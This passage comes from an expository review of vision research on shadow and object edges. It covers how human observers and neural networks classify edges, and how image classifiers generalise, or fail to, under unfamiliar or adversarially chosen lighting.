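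A third classifier, a filter-rectify-filter network, placed up to ten learned units between the filter responses and the answer. A single weighted sum can treat fine detail on the left of an edge as evidence for an object only if it gives the same detail on the right less weight, or even negative weight. The intermediate units let the network respond to a difference in texture whichever side has more fine detail. The table compares these classifiers with 18 people who sorted samples of the same patches online.

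| Who or what sorted the patches | Boundaries from 100 mostly different photographs | Boundaries from 20 of the shadow photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast alone | 67.7% | 68.5% |
| Gabor filter bank | 78.5% | 70.8% |
| Filter-rectify-filter network, ten units | 80.5% | 73.6% |
| Median person | 69% in each of two sessions | 74% |
| Best person | 80.5% and 75.5% | 80% |

The figures usually quoted, nearly 80% accuracy for the filter bank and above 80% for the network, apply only to the left-hand column. When both kinds of edge came from the same photographs, the filter bank was hardly better than contrast alone. DiMattina and colleagues suspect that 20 photographs were too few to learn from, and the network's 91.2% accuracy on its training patches does suggest overfitting. But differences between the two groups of photographs may also have raised the scores in the left-hand column, and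 the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Networks tell shadow edges from object edges more accurately in familiar scenes. When DiMattina and colleagues drew training and test patches from the same photographs, the networks' accuracy approached 90%. On the smaller set, the network's accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower for unfamiliar photographs, although the camera and the general kind of scene were the same.

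### Where blur and texture help, and where they fail

Penumbral blur is the most obvious physical sign of a shadow, and the trained classifiers used it. When DiMattina and colleagues tested them on artificial edges of fixed contrast, both the filter bank and the network became more likely to classify an edge as a shadow as its blur increased. Yet a single measure of a patch's fine detail did not help the contrast classifier. Shadow patches had less fine detail on average, but fine detail also comes from texture, so a blurred shadow on gravel can contain more of it than the sharp outline of a smooth vase.

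Texture can help because a shadow darkens a surface without changing its texture, while an object's edge usually separates two different materials. To test whether the classifiers used texture, DiMattina and colleagues replaced every pixel on each side of a surface boundary with the average of that side. This removed the texture but kept the contrast between the two sides. Among patches that the network had classified correctly, the odds it gave in favour of a surface boundary typically fell to half their original value in the larger set and to about an eighth in the smaller one. The filter bank was less affected.

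The averaging also made every edge perfectly sharp, which should have pushed the network's answers toward boundaries. Many boundaries that it had mistaken for blurred shadows did score more like boundaries afterward. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to selection, since patches chosen for their extreme scores tend to score closer to the middle after any alteration. Still, the network's greater sensitivity is to be expected from a design suited to comparing textures.

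Each cue can fail in ordinary scenes. On a hazy day, ambient light makes shadows faint, so their contrast is similar to that of weak object edges. Blur can mislead when an object is close to the surface it shades, which makes the shadow sharp, or when the object itself is out of focus. Texture fails where leaves overlap other leaves, and it doesn't help on surfaces too smooth to have any.

All three cues, even combined, fail to identify a hard shadow on a plain wall. The patch shows two even greys with a sharp line between them, and two-tone paint or a sheet of card held in front of the wall could produce the same pixels. A classifier that sees only this patch can do no better than guess from how common each cause is. Colour would add little if the wall is white and the light on both sides has the same colour. Telling the causes apart requires evidence from outside the patch, such as an object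 whose outline matches the shadow's.

Colour helps on less bare surfaces. DiMattina and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people told shadow edges from changes of material more accurately in colour than in grey, and more accurately in larger patches. They deliberately left colour out of their own study, partly because many animals see little or no colour.

### People use blur more than texture

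On the larger set of boundaries, the median person in the 2022 study did clearly worse than the filter bank and the network, and only the best people matched them. Individual scores are somewhat unreliable because each session had only 200 patches, and a person who did well in one session often did not stand out in another. The best score among the 18 people therefore includes some luck. A majority vote of the group is steadier, and it was right on 76.5% to 84.5% of the patches, depending on the session. The group mistook shadow edges for object edges about as often as the reverse.

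DiMattina and colleagues also compared people's answers with the models' patch by patch. The share of people who called a patch a surface boundary had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the network's confidence and 0.62 with the filter bank's. Because the network was more sensitive to texture, they suggested that people might be using texture too. In a laboratory repetition with 15 other people, the gap between the two correlations was smaller and not statistically significant. A correlation over natural patches also cannot show which cue people used, because blur, contrast and texture vary together.

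In *Local cues enable classification of image patches as surfaces, object boundaries*, DiMattina, Sterk and colleagues (2026) made image patches by joining two natural textures along a border. They separately varied how sharp the border was, how much the brightness changed across it and how much the textures differed. People then classified each patch as a shadow, an object boundary or plain texture with neither. They had first practised on natural patches until they could classify those correctly, according to a preprint of the same study (DiMattina, Sterk and colleagues, 2025).

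Sharpness had a large effect. A bigger change in brightness made people more likely to answer "object" if the border was sharp and "shadow" if it was blurred. Texture made little difference, except where the border was sharp and the brightness did not change. The direct test therefore confirms that people use blur but gives much less support to the idea that they rely on texture. The pattern was the same for all five sets of texture pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to an odd choice of material.

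People also used brightness somewhat differently from the 2022 classifiers. Higher contrast made the classifiers more likely to label an edge as a shadow, even when the edge was sharp, but it made people more likely to answer "object". The tasks differed slightly, though, because people could also answer "texture", and a very faint edge may have looked like part of a texture.

### Edges where the distance changes

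All these studies rely on people's judgement of what caused an edge. In *Local depth edge detection in humans and deep neural networks*, Ehinger, Adams and colleagues instead used a laser scanner, which measured the distance to the surfaces in a panoramic photograph at each of 60 outdoor locations around Southampton. They counted an edge in the photograph as a depth edge if the surface on one side was at least about 22% further away than the surface on the other, and as a non-depth edge if the scanner had found no matching edge at all.

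Non-depth edges include shadow edges, but also painted lines and other changes of material. A network that separates depth edges from non-depth edges has therefore learned something useful for finding objects, but it may not have learned to recognise shadows. The task was also easier than it would be on a whole photograph, because it used only the 13% of edges that met the definition of a depth edge and the 25% that met the definition of a non-depth edge. It left out the other 62%, which had small steps in distance.

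Ehinger and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 200,000 edges from 40 of the locations and tested it on the other 20. Its accuracy rose from 83% with patches of 8 by 8 pixels to 86% with patches of 32 by 32, so most of the useful evidence was very close to the edge. Eight people who sorted 800 of the test patches did worse. *Use of Local Image Information in Depth Edge Classification* (Ehinger, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that people scored between 65% and 74%, depending on patch size, and the network between 82% and 86%.

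This does not prove that networks are better at the task in ordinary life. People practised on only 80 patches, and they saw them on a flat screen at lower contrast and resolution than in a real scene. They also agreed poorly with one another, scoring between 0.28 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The network gained part of its advantage from cues that people used less. Both relied on the contrast in brightness across the edge, but the network also used the patch's average brightness and how red or green it was. Its accuracy fell by about five points when Ehinger and colleagues rotated every edge to the vertical, and by more when they removed the colour. These cues may have more to do with outdoor scenes than with depth. A very bright patch may contain sky, and anything bordering the sky is nearly always closer. This rule works well in new places around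 Southampton but would presumably fail indoors, where a bright patch may be a lamp or a white wall.

### Naming the cause of every edge in a photograph

A patch classifier only has to label edges that someone has already found. RINDNet, which Pu and colleagues trained on their labelled photographs, has to find the edges in a whole image and also sort them into changes of depth, surface orientation, reflectance and illumination. They used 300 of the photographs for training and 200 for testing.

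The usual score for this task, the F-measure, combines the fraction of the network's marked pixels that are correct with the fraction of true edge pixels that it finds. It is 1 if both are perfect and low if either is low. RINDNet scored 0.800 when it only had to find edges, whatever their cause, but averaged 0.486 over the four separate types. The table gives its scores by type, along with those of two later networks on the same test photographs. The shares of edge pixels come from Pu, Huang and colleagues' counts in *Supplementary Material for the Paper*.

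| Cause of the edge | Share of edge pixels | RINDNet | ECT | SWIN-RIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 42% | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.733 |
| Surface orientation | 27% | 0.489 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Reflectance | 24% | 0.478 | 0.520 | 0.556 |
| Illumination | 7% | 0.280 | 0.371 | 0.452 |

RINDNet and the ten other detectors that Pu and colleagues adapted to the task all scored lowest on illumination edges. The best of those ten scored 0.290 on them, slightly more than RINDNet. Part of the difference between edge types comes from how rare illumination edges are, so the low scores alone don't show that shadow edges are the hardest to recognise.

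Suppose a detector finds 70% of the edge pixels of any type and mislabels 10% of the other edge pixels as that type. Among 1,000 edge pixels in the test photographs, about 425 belong to depth edges. The detector marks about 298 of these correctly and 58 others by mistake, for an F-measure of 0.76. Only about 66 of the 1,000 belong to illumination edges. The detector marks 46 of these correctly and 93 others by mistake, for an F-measure of 0.45, even though it is equally skilled at detecting both types. RINDNet's scores for the different edge types follow the same order as those types' shares of edge pixels.

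Rarity can also make illumination edges harder to learn. *ECT* attributes the weak results of earlier detectors to the shortage of examples, and notes that a much larger network had improved little on these edges. Its own network uses attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another, and learns a separate set of numbers for each of the four causes. It scored 0.371 on illumination edges, compared with 0.341 for another attention-based network with three times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

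Miao, Ishikawa and Oishi (2023), in *SWIN-RIND*, raised the score for illumination edges to 0.452 with a different attention-based network and a training penalty that also takes the whole edge map into account. This is the largest improvement for any of the four edge types, although illumination edges still score lowest. The exact value is a little uncertain, because the network scores only 0.412 on illumination edges when the best threshold is chosen for each photograph, which should normally do at least as well as one threshold fixed for all. Pu and colleagues published RINDNet++, a successor to their own network, in 2025.

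The gains from attention suggest that distant context matters, but local detail matters too. RINDNet uses early layers, which preserve fine detail, to detect illumination and reflectance edges. When Pu and colleagues used only a late layer for these two types, the score for illumination edges dropped from 0.280 to 0.223. Late layers cover more of the scene but in less detail, so the difference between a sharp edge and a blurred one is easily lost.

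*ECT* also tests six detectors, trained only on the 300 labelled photographs, on shadow edges in ISTD and SBU, two collections made for shadow detection. All six did better there than on illumination edges in their original test. RINDNet scored 0.547 on ISTD and 0.557 on SBU, and the *ECT* network scored 0.642 and 0.591. What the detectors learned evidently carried over to new photographs.

The higher scores don't mean that the new photographs improved the detectors' judgement. These two collections focus on shadows, so shadow edges are presumably much more common in them. Their labels also mark only shadow outlines, while the original labels include highlights and light sources. Some of the SBU labels are incomplete, and in one picture they omit the shadow edges of a pair of ski poles. The comparison supports the idea that rarity lowers the original scores, but doesn't show by how much.

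### Recognising things with shadows on them

Because shadow edges are easy to confuse with object edges, shadows might make objects harder to recognize. Braje, Legge and Kersten (2000) tested this in *Invariant recognition of natural objects in the presence of shadows*, using photographs of fruit and vegetables. They placed the flash either next to the camera, which left almost no visible shadow, or 45 degrees to one side. Twenty-four students named the food aloud as fast as they could.

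Shadows made no measurable difference to the students' speed or accuracy. The students took 1,037 milliseconds on average and were right 83% of the time with shadows, compared with 1,051 milliseconds and 82% without them. The result was the same even for blurred grey pictures, where colour and the softness of a shadow's border could no longer help. The shadows were easy to see, since other observers could pick the picture with more shadow out of a pair 96% of the time.

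To test whether people had relied on extra time to tell shadow edges from object edges, Braje and colleagues showed the pictures for only 30 milliseconds, followed immediately by a jumble of food images to interrupt further processing. Accuracy was lower overall, but again no lower with shadows than without them.

Shadows made foods harder to recognise in two-tone pictures, where everything darker than a set level becomes black and the rest white. A shadow's border then looks exactly like an object's. In the first half of the experiment, people recognised 63% of the foods with shadows and 71% of those without, and the shadows slowed them down by about 140 milliseconds. In the second half there was no significant difference. People may have learned where the shadows fell or become familiar with the foods.

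In *Which Edges Matter?*, Bansal, Kowdle and colleagues (2013) rendered scenes in which they could control which edges were visible, and asked people to recognise the objects. Edges due to depth and surface orientation helped most, while shadow and texture edges could confuse people. This fits the two-tone result better than the one for photographs. The results may differ because shadow edges do harm when a picture contains little besides edges, while a full photograph has enough other information to make up for it.

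The results with photographs don't show that human vision removes shadows before recognising objects. Braje and colleagues suggest that the overall shape of a banana or an apple survives most shadows, so people could recognise the fruit without identifying the shadow. In earlier work, they found that cast shadows do impair face matching, where small differences matter. The foods were also familiar, and each observer saw many pictures from each condition, so averaging could have hidden an early impairment like the one with the two-tone pictures.

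### Learning without edge labels

The edge classifiers and RINDNet learned from examples labelled with the cause of each edge. An ordinary image classifier learns only from the name of the object in each picture. Training penalises it for mistaking a shadow's border for an object's only if the mistake leads to a wrong name. Braje and colleagues' results suggest that such mistakes may not often do so, at least for objects with distinctive shapes. A classifier could therefore become accurate without learning what a shadow is. It might even use shadows as a cue, if some objects cast characteristic ones.

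Some indirect evidence suggests that useful features arise anyway. DiMattina and colleagues cite studies that found filters that respond to changes in colour but not in brightness in networks trained to classify colour photographs. Such a filter responds strongly at the border between a red surface and an equally bright green one, but barely responds at a shadow's border if the light on both sides has about the same colour. However, the same kind of network can also contain filters that respond to brightness, and finding a filter doesn't establish how much the network's final answer depends on it.

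One could also train a linear probe on a classifier's features to tell shadow edges from object edges. A high score alone would be weak evidence that the network had learned the distinction, because a linear classifier using DiMattina and colleagues' Gabor filters, which were fixed in advance, was right 78.5% of the time on the larger set. The probe would have to do clearly better than that on the same patches before one could credit the network's training. RINDNet started from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, but Pu and colleagues then trained it further on edge labels, so its scores don't show how well the original network could already tell these edges apart.

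Even a successful probe would show only that the information is available. Testing whether shadow edges affect a classifier's answers requires changing the light on an object without changing the object itself.

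## Classifiers tested under lighting withheld from training

In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) used a robot arm to photograph the same objects under several lights. They then trained a classifier on some object-light pairings and tested it on the others.

### Five objects under five lights

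The lighting experiment used five household objects: a stuffed dolphin, a stuffed whale, a metal basket, an artificial plant and a cup. The five lighting conditions were the ceiling light and a spotlight set to white, red, green or blue. Under each condition, the team placed every object in two ways, turned it to 20 orientations and photographed it from five camera angles. This gave 200 photographs for each of the 25 combinations of object and lighting.

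At the lowest diversity, each object appears in the training photographs under two of the five lights, and each light falls on two of the five objects. Sakai and colleagues drew the pairs at random within these limits. One possible grid looks like this:

| | Ceiling | White | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | seen | seen | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Whale | withheld | seen | seen | withheld | withheld |
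| Basket | withheld | withheld | seen | seen | withheld |
| Plant | withheld | withheld | withheld | seen | seen |
| Cup | seen | withheld | withheld | withheld | seen |

The network trains on the 10 seen pairs and then has to name the objects in photographs of the other 15, which are new combinations such as the cup in red light. Sakai and colleagues also trained networks with three and then four lights per object, which left 10 and 5 pairs for the test. The training set always had 800 photographs, so any rise in accuracy with diversity can't be due to more data. The number of photographs for each seen pair fell from 80 to 40 as the number of pairs grew.

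The design comes from *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether a network that had seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side would recognise the first from the side. Training on more combinations raised accuracy on the withheld ones, even with the same number of images, but lowered it on familiar ones. That study tested every network on the same withheld combinations. In the lighting experiment, the test pairs change with the training diversity, so some of the difference between diversity levels could come from easier or harder pairs. Five runs with new random grids reduce this problem but do not remove it.

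The classifier was ResNet-18, a standard network from 2016. It correctly classified more than 80% of new photographs of pairs seen in training at nearly every diversity. On withheld pairs, it did much worse at the two lower diversities and still lost more than 10% when each object had four lights. Sakai and colleagues plot the exact averages as bars. The ranges they give in the text also cover three other datasets (digits in different positions, toy vehicles, and rendered cars seen from different directions), so they don't isolate the effect of light.

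More precise figures for the lighting photographs come from a separate run that the team used to choose training settings. The table shows the best accuracy that two modified versions of the training reached on withheld pairs in that run. Guessing would give 20%.

| Lights per object | Seen pairs | Withheld pairs | Tuned batch normalisation | Invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 15 | 32.3% | 46.3% |
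| 3 of 5 | 15 | 10 | 57.6% | 74.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 20 | 5 | 67.5% | 81.5% |

The search for the best batch normalisation setting included the default one, so apart from chance variation, plain ResNet-18 can't have done better than the tuned figures of 32.3%, 57.6% and 67.5% in that run. All the figures in the table are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of many attempts on a single grid.

### The light as a clue to the object

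A network can fail on a red-lit cup because the cup looks too different in red light, or because the network has learned to use the light as a shortcut. In the grid above, every red-lit training photograph shows a whale or a basket. A network that used only the colour of the light could guess between those two objects and be right half the time on seen pairs. It would always be wrong on withheld pairs, since the right answer is never one of those two.

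The grid used by Sakai and colleagues creates a misleading correlation of this kind, although they say that biased lighting need not do so. The correlation weakens as diversity rises. The light alone gives the right answer for a third of the seen photographs with three lights per object, and for a quarter with four. Some of the benefit of diversity may therefore come from making the light a less reliable clue, but how much can't be determined from the accuracies alone. Examining the wrong answers could help. At the lowest diversity, two of the four possible wrong answers for any withheld photograph are objects the network saw under that light. If these two attract well over half of the mistakes, the network is probably using the light as a clue.

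The lighting also makes the experiment a test of tolerance to strongly coloured light much more than of the ability to ignore a moving shadow. The spotlight stood in the same place for all four of its colours, 23 centimetres in front of the object, so a given arrangement of object and camera produces much the same shadows in four of the five conditions. Those four differ mainly in colour, and they differ drastically. The team set red, green and blue to full saturation, which probably left most of the signal in one of the camera's three colour channels.

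The task was easier because there was only one cup, so the network never had to recognise a cup of a different shape. But training started from random weights and had to set roughly 11 million of them using 800 photographs, without the usual artificial variations such as flipped or shifted copies, which made the task harder. A network already trained on a large collection of photographs would presumably lose less accuracy.

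### Three changes to training

Sakai and colleagues tried three ways to improve accuracy on withheld pairs without adding photographs or giving the network information about the lighting.

The simplest way to improve accuracy on withheld pairs of object and lighting is to train for longer. Training usually stops when accuracy on held-back photographs of seen pairs stops improving, which took at most 100 passes through the data here. Sakai and colleagues continued to 1,000 passes. On the lighting photographs with three lights per object, accuracy on seen pairs levelled off early while accuracy on withheld pairs kept rising, so an engineer who checked only the seen pairs would have stopped too soon.

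Another change concerns batch normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales a layer's inputs to a standard average and spread. During training, it computes these from the current batch of photographs. For testing, it relies on a running average built up over training:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × batch average

With the momentum, β, at its default of 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last 100 batches, or four passes through the 800 photographs at 32 per batch. At 0.9, it covers about ten batches. Sakai and colleagues tried five values between 0.01 and 0.99 and found the default too high in almost every case. They suggest that statistics from training may not suit images from other conditions. However, lowering the momentum only makes the average follow the latest training batches more closely. It adds no images from those other conditions, so it is unclear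 why it should help with withheld pairs. Tuning the momentum usually improved accuracy, but it was never the most effective of the three changes on any dataset at any diversity.

The invariance loss works more directly. Training normally minimises a penalty for wrong answers. Sakai and colleagues added a second penalty for responding differently to two photographs of the same object:

total penalty = classification penalty + λ × distance between g(x) and g(x′)

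Here x and x′ are the two photographs, g is the activity of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the answer, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. The pairs are random, so the two photographs may differ in light, orientation, camera angle or all of these. The second penalty would be zero if the network responded the same way to every image, but the penalty for wrong answers would then be large.

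This training does not use the withheld photographs. If the cup appears under white, red and ceiling light, the penalty pushes the network to respond alike to those three. The network will respond the same way to a blue-lit cup only if it relies on something that also stays the same under blue light, such as the outline of the handle. On the lighting photographs with three lights per object, the invariance loss raised accuracy on withheld pairs by about 20 percentage points, the clearest gain on light in the study.

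Combining all three changes did worse than ordinary training in 7 of 12 comparisons across the four datasets, and Sakai and colleagues advise against it. On the lighting photographs, however, the combination beat ordinary training at two of the three diversities and the best single change at two of the three. Three comparisons are too few to recommend the combination, but they give little reason to rule it out for lighting.

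The settings are difficult to choose in practice. Sakai and colleagues picked them by accuracy on withheld pairs in the separate run. They searched 100 combinations of learning rate, λ and how often to draw new pairs for the invariance loss, and five learning rates for ordinary training. The reported averages come from other runs, so this search doesn't simply inflate them. But choosing settings this way requires labelled photographs of objects under the missing lights, and someone who had those could also train on them.

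### Do the neurons ignore the light?

Sakai and colleagues also examined what had changed inside the networks, using a score for single neurons from the viewpoint study by Madan and colleagues. A neuron that helps with withheld pairs should respond strongly to one object and weakly to the rest, whatever the lighting.

The score starts from the neuron's average activity for each object under each light, on a scale from 0 to 1. The object with the highest average across all lights is the neuron's preferred object. If a is the average activity for that object and b the average for all the others, then

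selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for the preferred object across the lights)

The neuron's final score is the square root of the product of its selectivity and invariance. Suppose a neuron prefers the cup, with activities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 under four lights but only 0.3 under blue light, and averages 0.1 for the other objects. Its selectivity is 0.75, its invariance is 0.4 and its score is about 0.55. If training raises its response to the blue-lit cup to 0.8, selectivity rises only to 0.78, but invariance doubles to 0.8 and the score reaches 0.79. Multiplying the two measures excludes neurons that are invariant only because their output never changes.

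Sakai and colleagues scored the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer and used the highest-scoring fifth to summarise each network. Across all datasets, diversities and training methods, this summary had a correlation of 0.891 with accuracy on withheld pairs. Several things could produce this strong correlation. It pools the lighting photographs with the three datasets on position and orientation, and greater diversity raises both the score and the accuracy. The score also includes the neurons' responses to the withheld photographs. These neurons feed directly into the answer. If they respond to a blue-lit cup as they do to any other cup, the network will usually name it correctly, so the score and the accuracy partly measure the same thing.

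Comparing classifiers that differ only in training method is a stricter way to check whether the score and accuracy rise together. Each of the three changes to training was compared with ordinary training once for every combination of dataset and diversity, which gives 12 cases per change and 36 in total. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 26 cases where the score rose, and in 6 of the 10 where it did not. If score and accuracy were unrelated and the 36 cases independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 13. Longer training fits the explanation least well, because it raised accuracy in nine of its 12 cases but the score in only six.

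Sakai and colleagues say that increases in the score precede the gains in accuracy, but these counts show only that the two tend to occur together. The invariance loss comes closest to a causal test, because it pushes directly for invariant neurons. It raised the score in 10 of 12 cases, and accuracy rose in all 10. But the loss might also help in other ways, such as keeping a large network from memorising a small set of photographs. Sakai and colleagues accept that where accuracy rose without the score, another mechanism may be at work or the score may miss some of the invariance. Only 9 of the 36 cases involve light.

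### Withholding a whole kind of lighting

In the grid experiment, every light appeared in training on at least one object. But in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) kept a whole set of lighting conditions out of training. They rendered furnished rooms, modelled on scans of real ones, under five sets of lighting. They trained object classifiers on one to four of these sets and tested them on the fifth. Presumably every kind of object appears in every set, in which case the lighting no longer helps identify the object. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet.

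ResNet-18 was right 85% of the time under the unseen lighting after training on one lighting set, and 94% after training on four. More varied lighting helped even though the number of training images stayed the same, as it did in the grid experiment and for Flachot and colleagues' colour networks.

Accuracy fell much less under new lighting than in the grid experiment, even though the lighting was new in a stronger sense. The ImageNet training probably helped, and the absence of a misleading link between light and object may have helped too. Lights suited to furnished rooms may also differ less from one another than a red spotlight and a blue one. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects at once, they can't show which matters most. They do show that ResNet-18 doesn't always perform as badly under unfamiliar light as it did on the goods photographed by the robot arm.

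Lighting was also the easiest to handle of the three changes that Madan and colleagues tested. With one training set, ResNet-18 scored 64% on unseen materials and 63% on unseen viewpoints. Training on four sets raised these scores to 89% and 73%.

When the tests were repeated on photographs of toy vehicles, accuracy under unseen lighting rose from 93% to 100%. But the lighting there was simulated by changing the white balance, which shifts the colours of the whole picture and leaves every shadow in place, so the perfect score is probably weak evidence of how well the classifiers handle real changes of light.

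On the rendered rooms, the vision transformer, a newer network that uses attention in place of ResNet's convolutions, reached 91% under unseen lighting, compared with 85% for ResNet-18. Both networks received only the cropped object. Adding a second branch that processed the whole room raised the transformer to 97% and ResNet-18 to 95%. HDNet, which Madan and colleagues built around the same two-branch idea, reached 98% after training on four lighting sets. It also used a contrastive penalty that compared images across changes of light, material and viewpoint.

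Madan and colleagues compare HDNet with methods designed for unfamiliar conditions, most of which scored between 75% and 83%. The size of HDNet's lead is hard to interpret. One of the other methods, which scored 83%, is empirical risk minimisation, the technical name for ordinary training. Yet ordinary training of ResNet-18 on four lighting sets gave 94% in their other experiment. Some difference in the networks or their settings must explain the gap, and it may also have lowered the other methods' scores.

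Comparing the same network with and without the second branch gives better evidence that the surroundings help. They could help by revealing the light, as the coloured patches on the back wall did for Flachot and colleagues' networks. They could also help by suggesting what the object is, since a dark rectangle on a desk is probably a monitor in any light. HDNet's lead over the specialised methods was even larger for unseen materials, where it scored 94% and they scored about 75%. Knowing the light would not obviously help much with unseen materials, so a good part of the benefit may come from guessing the object from the room.

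## Average and worst-case lighting in broadly trained models

Sakai and colleagues trained their classifier from scratch on 800 photographs. Most vision systems start from a network already trained on millions of photographs taken in all kinds of light, which might help them cope better. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, tested eleven pretrained networks and found that the colour of the light hardly affected most of them. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained networks on about 0.5 million rendered pictures with widely varied lighting. They then searched for small changes of light that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and often found them. Both findings could be true of the same network, because the first is an average over many lights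 and the second concerns the worst light a search can find.

### Coloured light on new objects

Ibrahim and colleagues placed 3D models of objects, 50 in each of 54 classes, against photographic backgrounds. They varied the object's pose, size and position in the frame, the background, and the colour of a spotlight, which gave about 7 million images. Each factor had a standard value. To test light colour alone, they stepped the spotlight through 101 evenly spaced hues and kept the other factors at their standard values.

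The networks included ResNet-50, several vision transformers and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. Ibrahim and colleagues adapted each network to the 54 classes in two ways. Linear evaluation trains only a linear probe on the frozen network, while fine-tuning adjusts all its weights. In the main test, the training images showed every object in its standard setting, and the test images showed new objects. The table gives the average accuracy on new objects in the standard setting and the average change when one factor varied.

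| What varied | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% correct | 82.7% correct |
| Light colour | −2.1 points | −3.2 points |
| Position | −5.8 | −6.4 |
| Size | −22.7 | −20.2 |
| Background | −26.2 | −22.1 |
| Pose | −42.0 | −50.0 |

After fine-tuning, coloured light lowered the accuracy of MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, by 14.6 points. The other ten networks lost an average of 2.1 points. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a network has to attend closely to colour to fill in missing pixels. In linear evaluation MAE lost only 2.4 points, but its accuracy was just 21% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

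The five factors did not include the spotlight's direction, so the small loss is not evidence that these networks can cope with moving shadows.

Even the networks' tolerance of coloured light was easy to lose. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned them on images in which the light changed colour for only half of the classes. This opened a gap of about 50 points on the classes that had always appeared in standard light. Varying other factors in the same way produced similar gaps, from 46 points for position and background to 60 for pose. These factors differ widely in difficulty in the main test, so the lopsided training data probably caused the gaps. Coloured light had become a sign that the object belonged to one of the varied classes, the same kind of shortcut that Sakai and colleagues' grid made possible.

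### Searching for a light that changes the answer

Madan and colleagues rendered 3D models from 11 categories, with 40 models per category and about 1,000 pictures per model. Each picture had one to four lights with random positions, directions, sizes and colours, and a random camera position. Every object had the same plain material and background, so the networks could not use either to recognise it. The test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, unlike in the experiments with withheld lights.

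They then ran an automated search that started from correctly classified pictures. It repeatedly made small changes to the lamps, favouring changes that brought the network closer to a mistake, and stayed within the range of lights used in training. The table shows each network's ordinary accuracy and the search results. The last column is the average change in the light settings for successful searches, as a share of their full range.

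| Network | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects | Correct answers broken | Change of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 42% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.76 | 0.70 | 36% | 5.4% |
| Anti-aliased network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 40% | 7.0% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 0.80 | 0.72 | 25% | 6.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 65% | 4.6% |
| DeiT | 0.63 | 0.64 | 51% | 4.5% |
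| DeiT, distilled | 0.64 | 0.65 | 55% | 4.5% |

The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are convolutional designs meant to tolerate small shifts of the image, and the last three rows are transformers. If the starting pictures were typical, ResNet-18's accuracy on familiar objects drops from 75% to about 44% when counting only correct answers that the search could not turn wrong, and the ViT's drops from 58% to about 20%. Moving the camera caused even more errors. For ResNet-18, the search found a mistake in 71% of cases, changing the camera's position by an average of only 1.8%.

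A 6.5% change in the light may still be visible, because the percentage measures how far the settings moved rather than how different the two pictures look to a person. The lamps' coordinates run from −8 to 8, so 6.5% of that range is about one unit. If the whole change went into moving one lamp sideways, and that lamp were four units from the object, it would swing by about 15 degrees, enough to shift the shading noticeably.

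Madan and colleagues looked for scene settings in which the networks were especially likely to fail, but found no clear pattern. The mistakes were scattered among ordinary views, so keeping the camera or lamps out of some difficult region would not be enough to avoid them.

### Why a good average allows a bad worst case

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers when the light varies at random. Worst-case accuracy is the share of scenes that a network classifies correctly under every light in a permitted range. If a network misclassifies a scene under just one light out of thousands, its average accuracy barely changes, but the scene counts as a failure in worst-case accuracy.

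Suppose that 2% of the lights close to the original one cause a network to fail, and that the failures are independent. The network's average accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the chance that 100 randomly chosen lights include at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Real failures are not independent, because similar lights produce similar pictures, and they may be concentrated in a few scenes. If 10% of the scenes fail under a fifth of the nearby lights and the rest never fail, the average loss is still 2 points, but even a perfect search for the worst light can break only 10% of the answers. The average is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, so one has to measure both.

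A search can also find failures too rare to noticeably change an average, because it moves toward lighting that lowers the network's confidence instead of trying lights at random. But it can miss failures too, so some of the 58% of ResNet-18's answers that survived might have failed in a longer search.

Madan and colleagues give a more extreme example from a much simpler task. They trained networks to separate two groups of random points, each point a list of 20 to 500 numbers. In one group all the numbers lay between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40. The networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly. But unless the training set was very large, the search found a misclassified point near practically every correctly classified one, still within its group's range. Robustness required almost a hundred times as much training data with 100 numbers per point as with 20,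 and with 500 numbers, 10 million training points were not enough.

Their explanation is that when data has many dimensions, most points lie close to a boundary between classes, but training examples right beside the boundary are extremely rare. The network puts the boundary slightly in the wrong place, and a search finds images that fall between the learned boundary and the true one. A rendered picture with four lamps takes 54 numbers to describe, 11 for each lamp and 10 for the camera, so 1,000 pictures per object cover the possibilities very thinly.

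The explanation fits lighting less well than it fits the random points. No change of light turns a chair into a table, so changing only the lighting never crosses a true boundary between the two. At most, a chair under some lights may produce a picture that closely resembles a table. Madan and colleagues note that they plotted the boundary for the random points but could not do so for images because it is hard to define there. The search results show that the failures exist, but they support this explanation of the cause only indirectly.

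The difference between average and worst case may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ. Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the colour of one light, while Madan and colleagues also changed its position, direction and size. The networks and their training differed too. A cleaner comparison would measure both the average and the worst case on the same models.

### Both measurements on the same photographs

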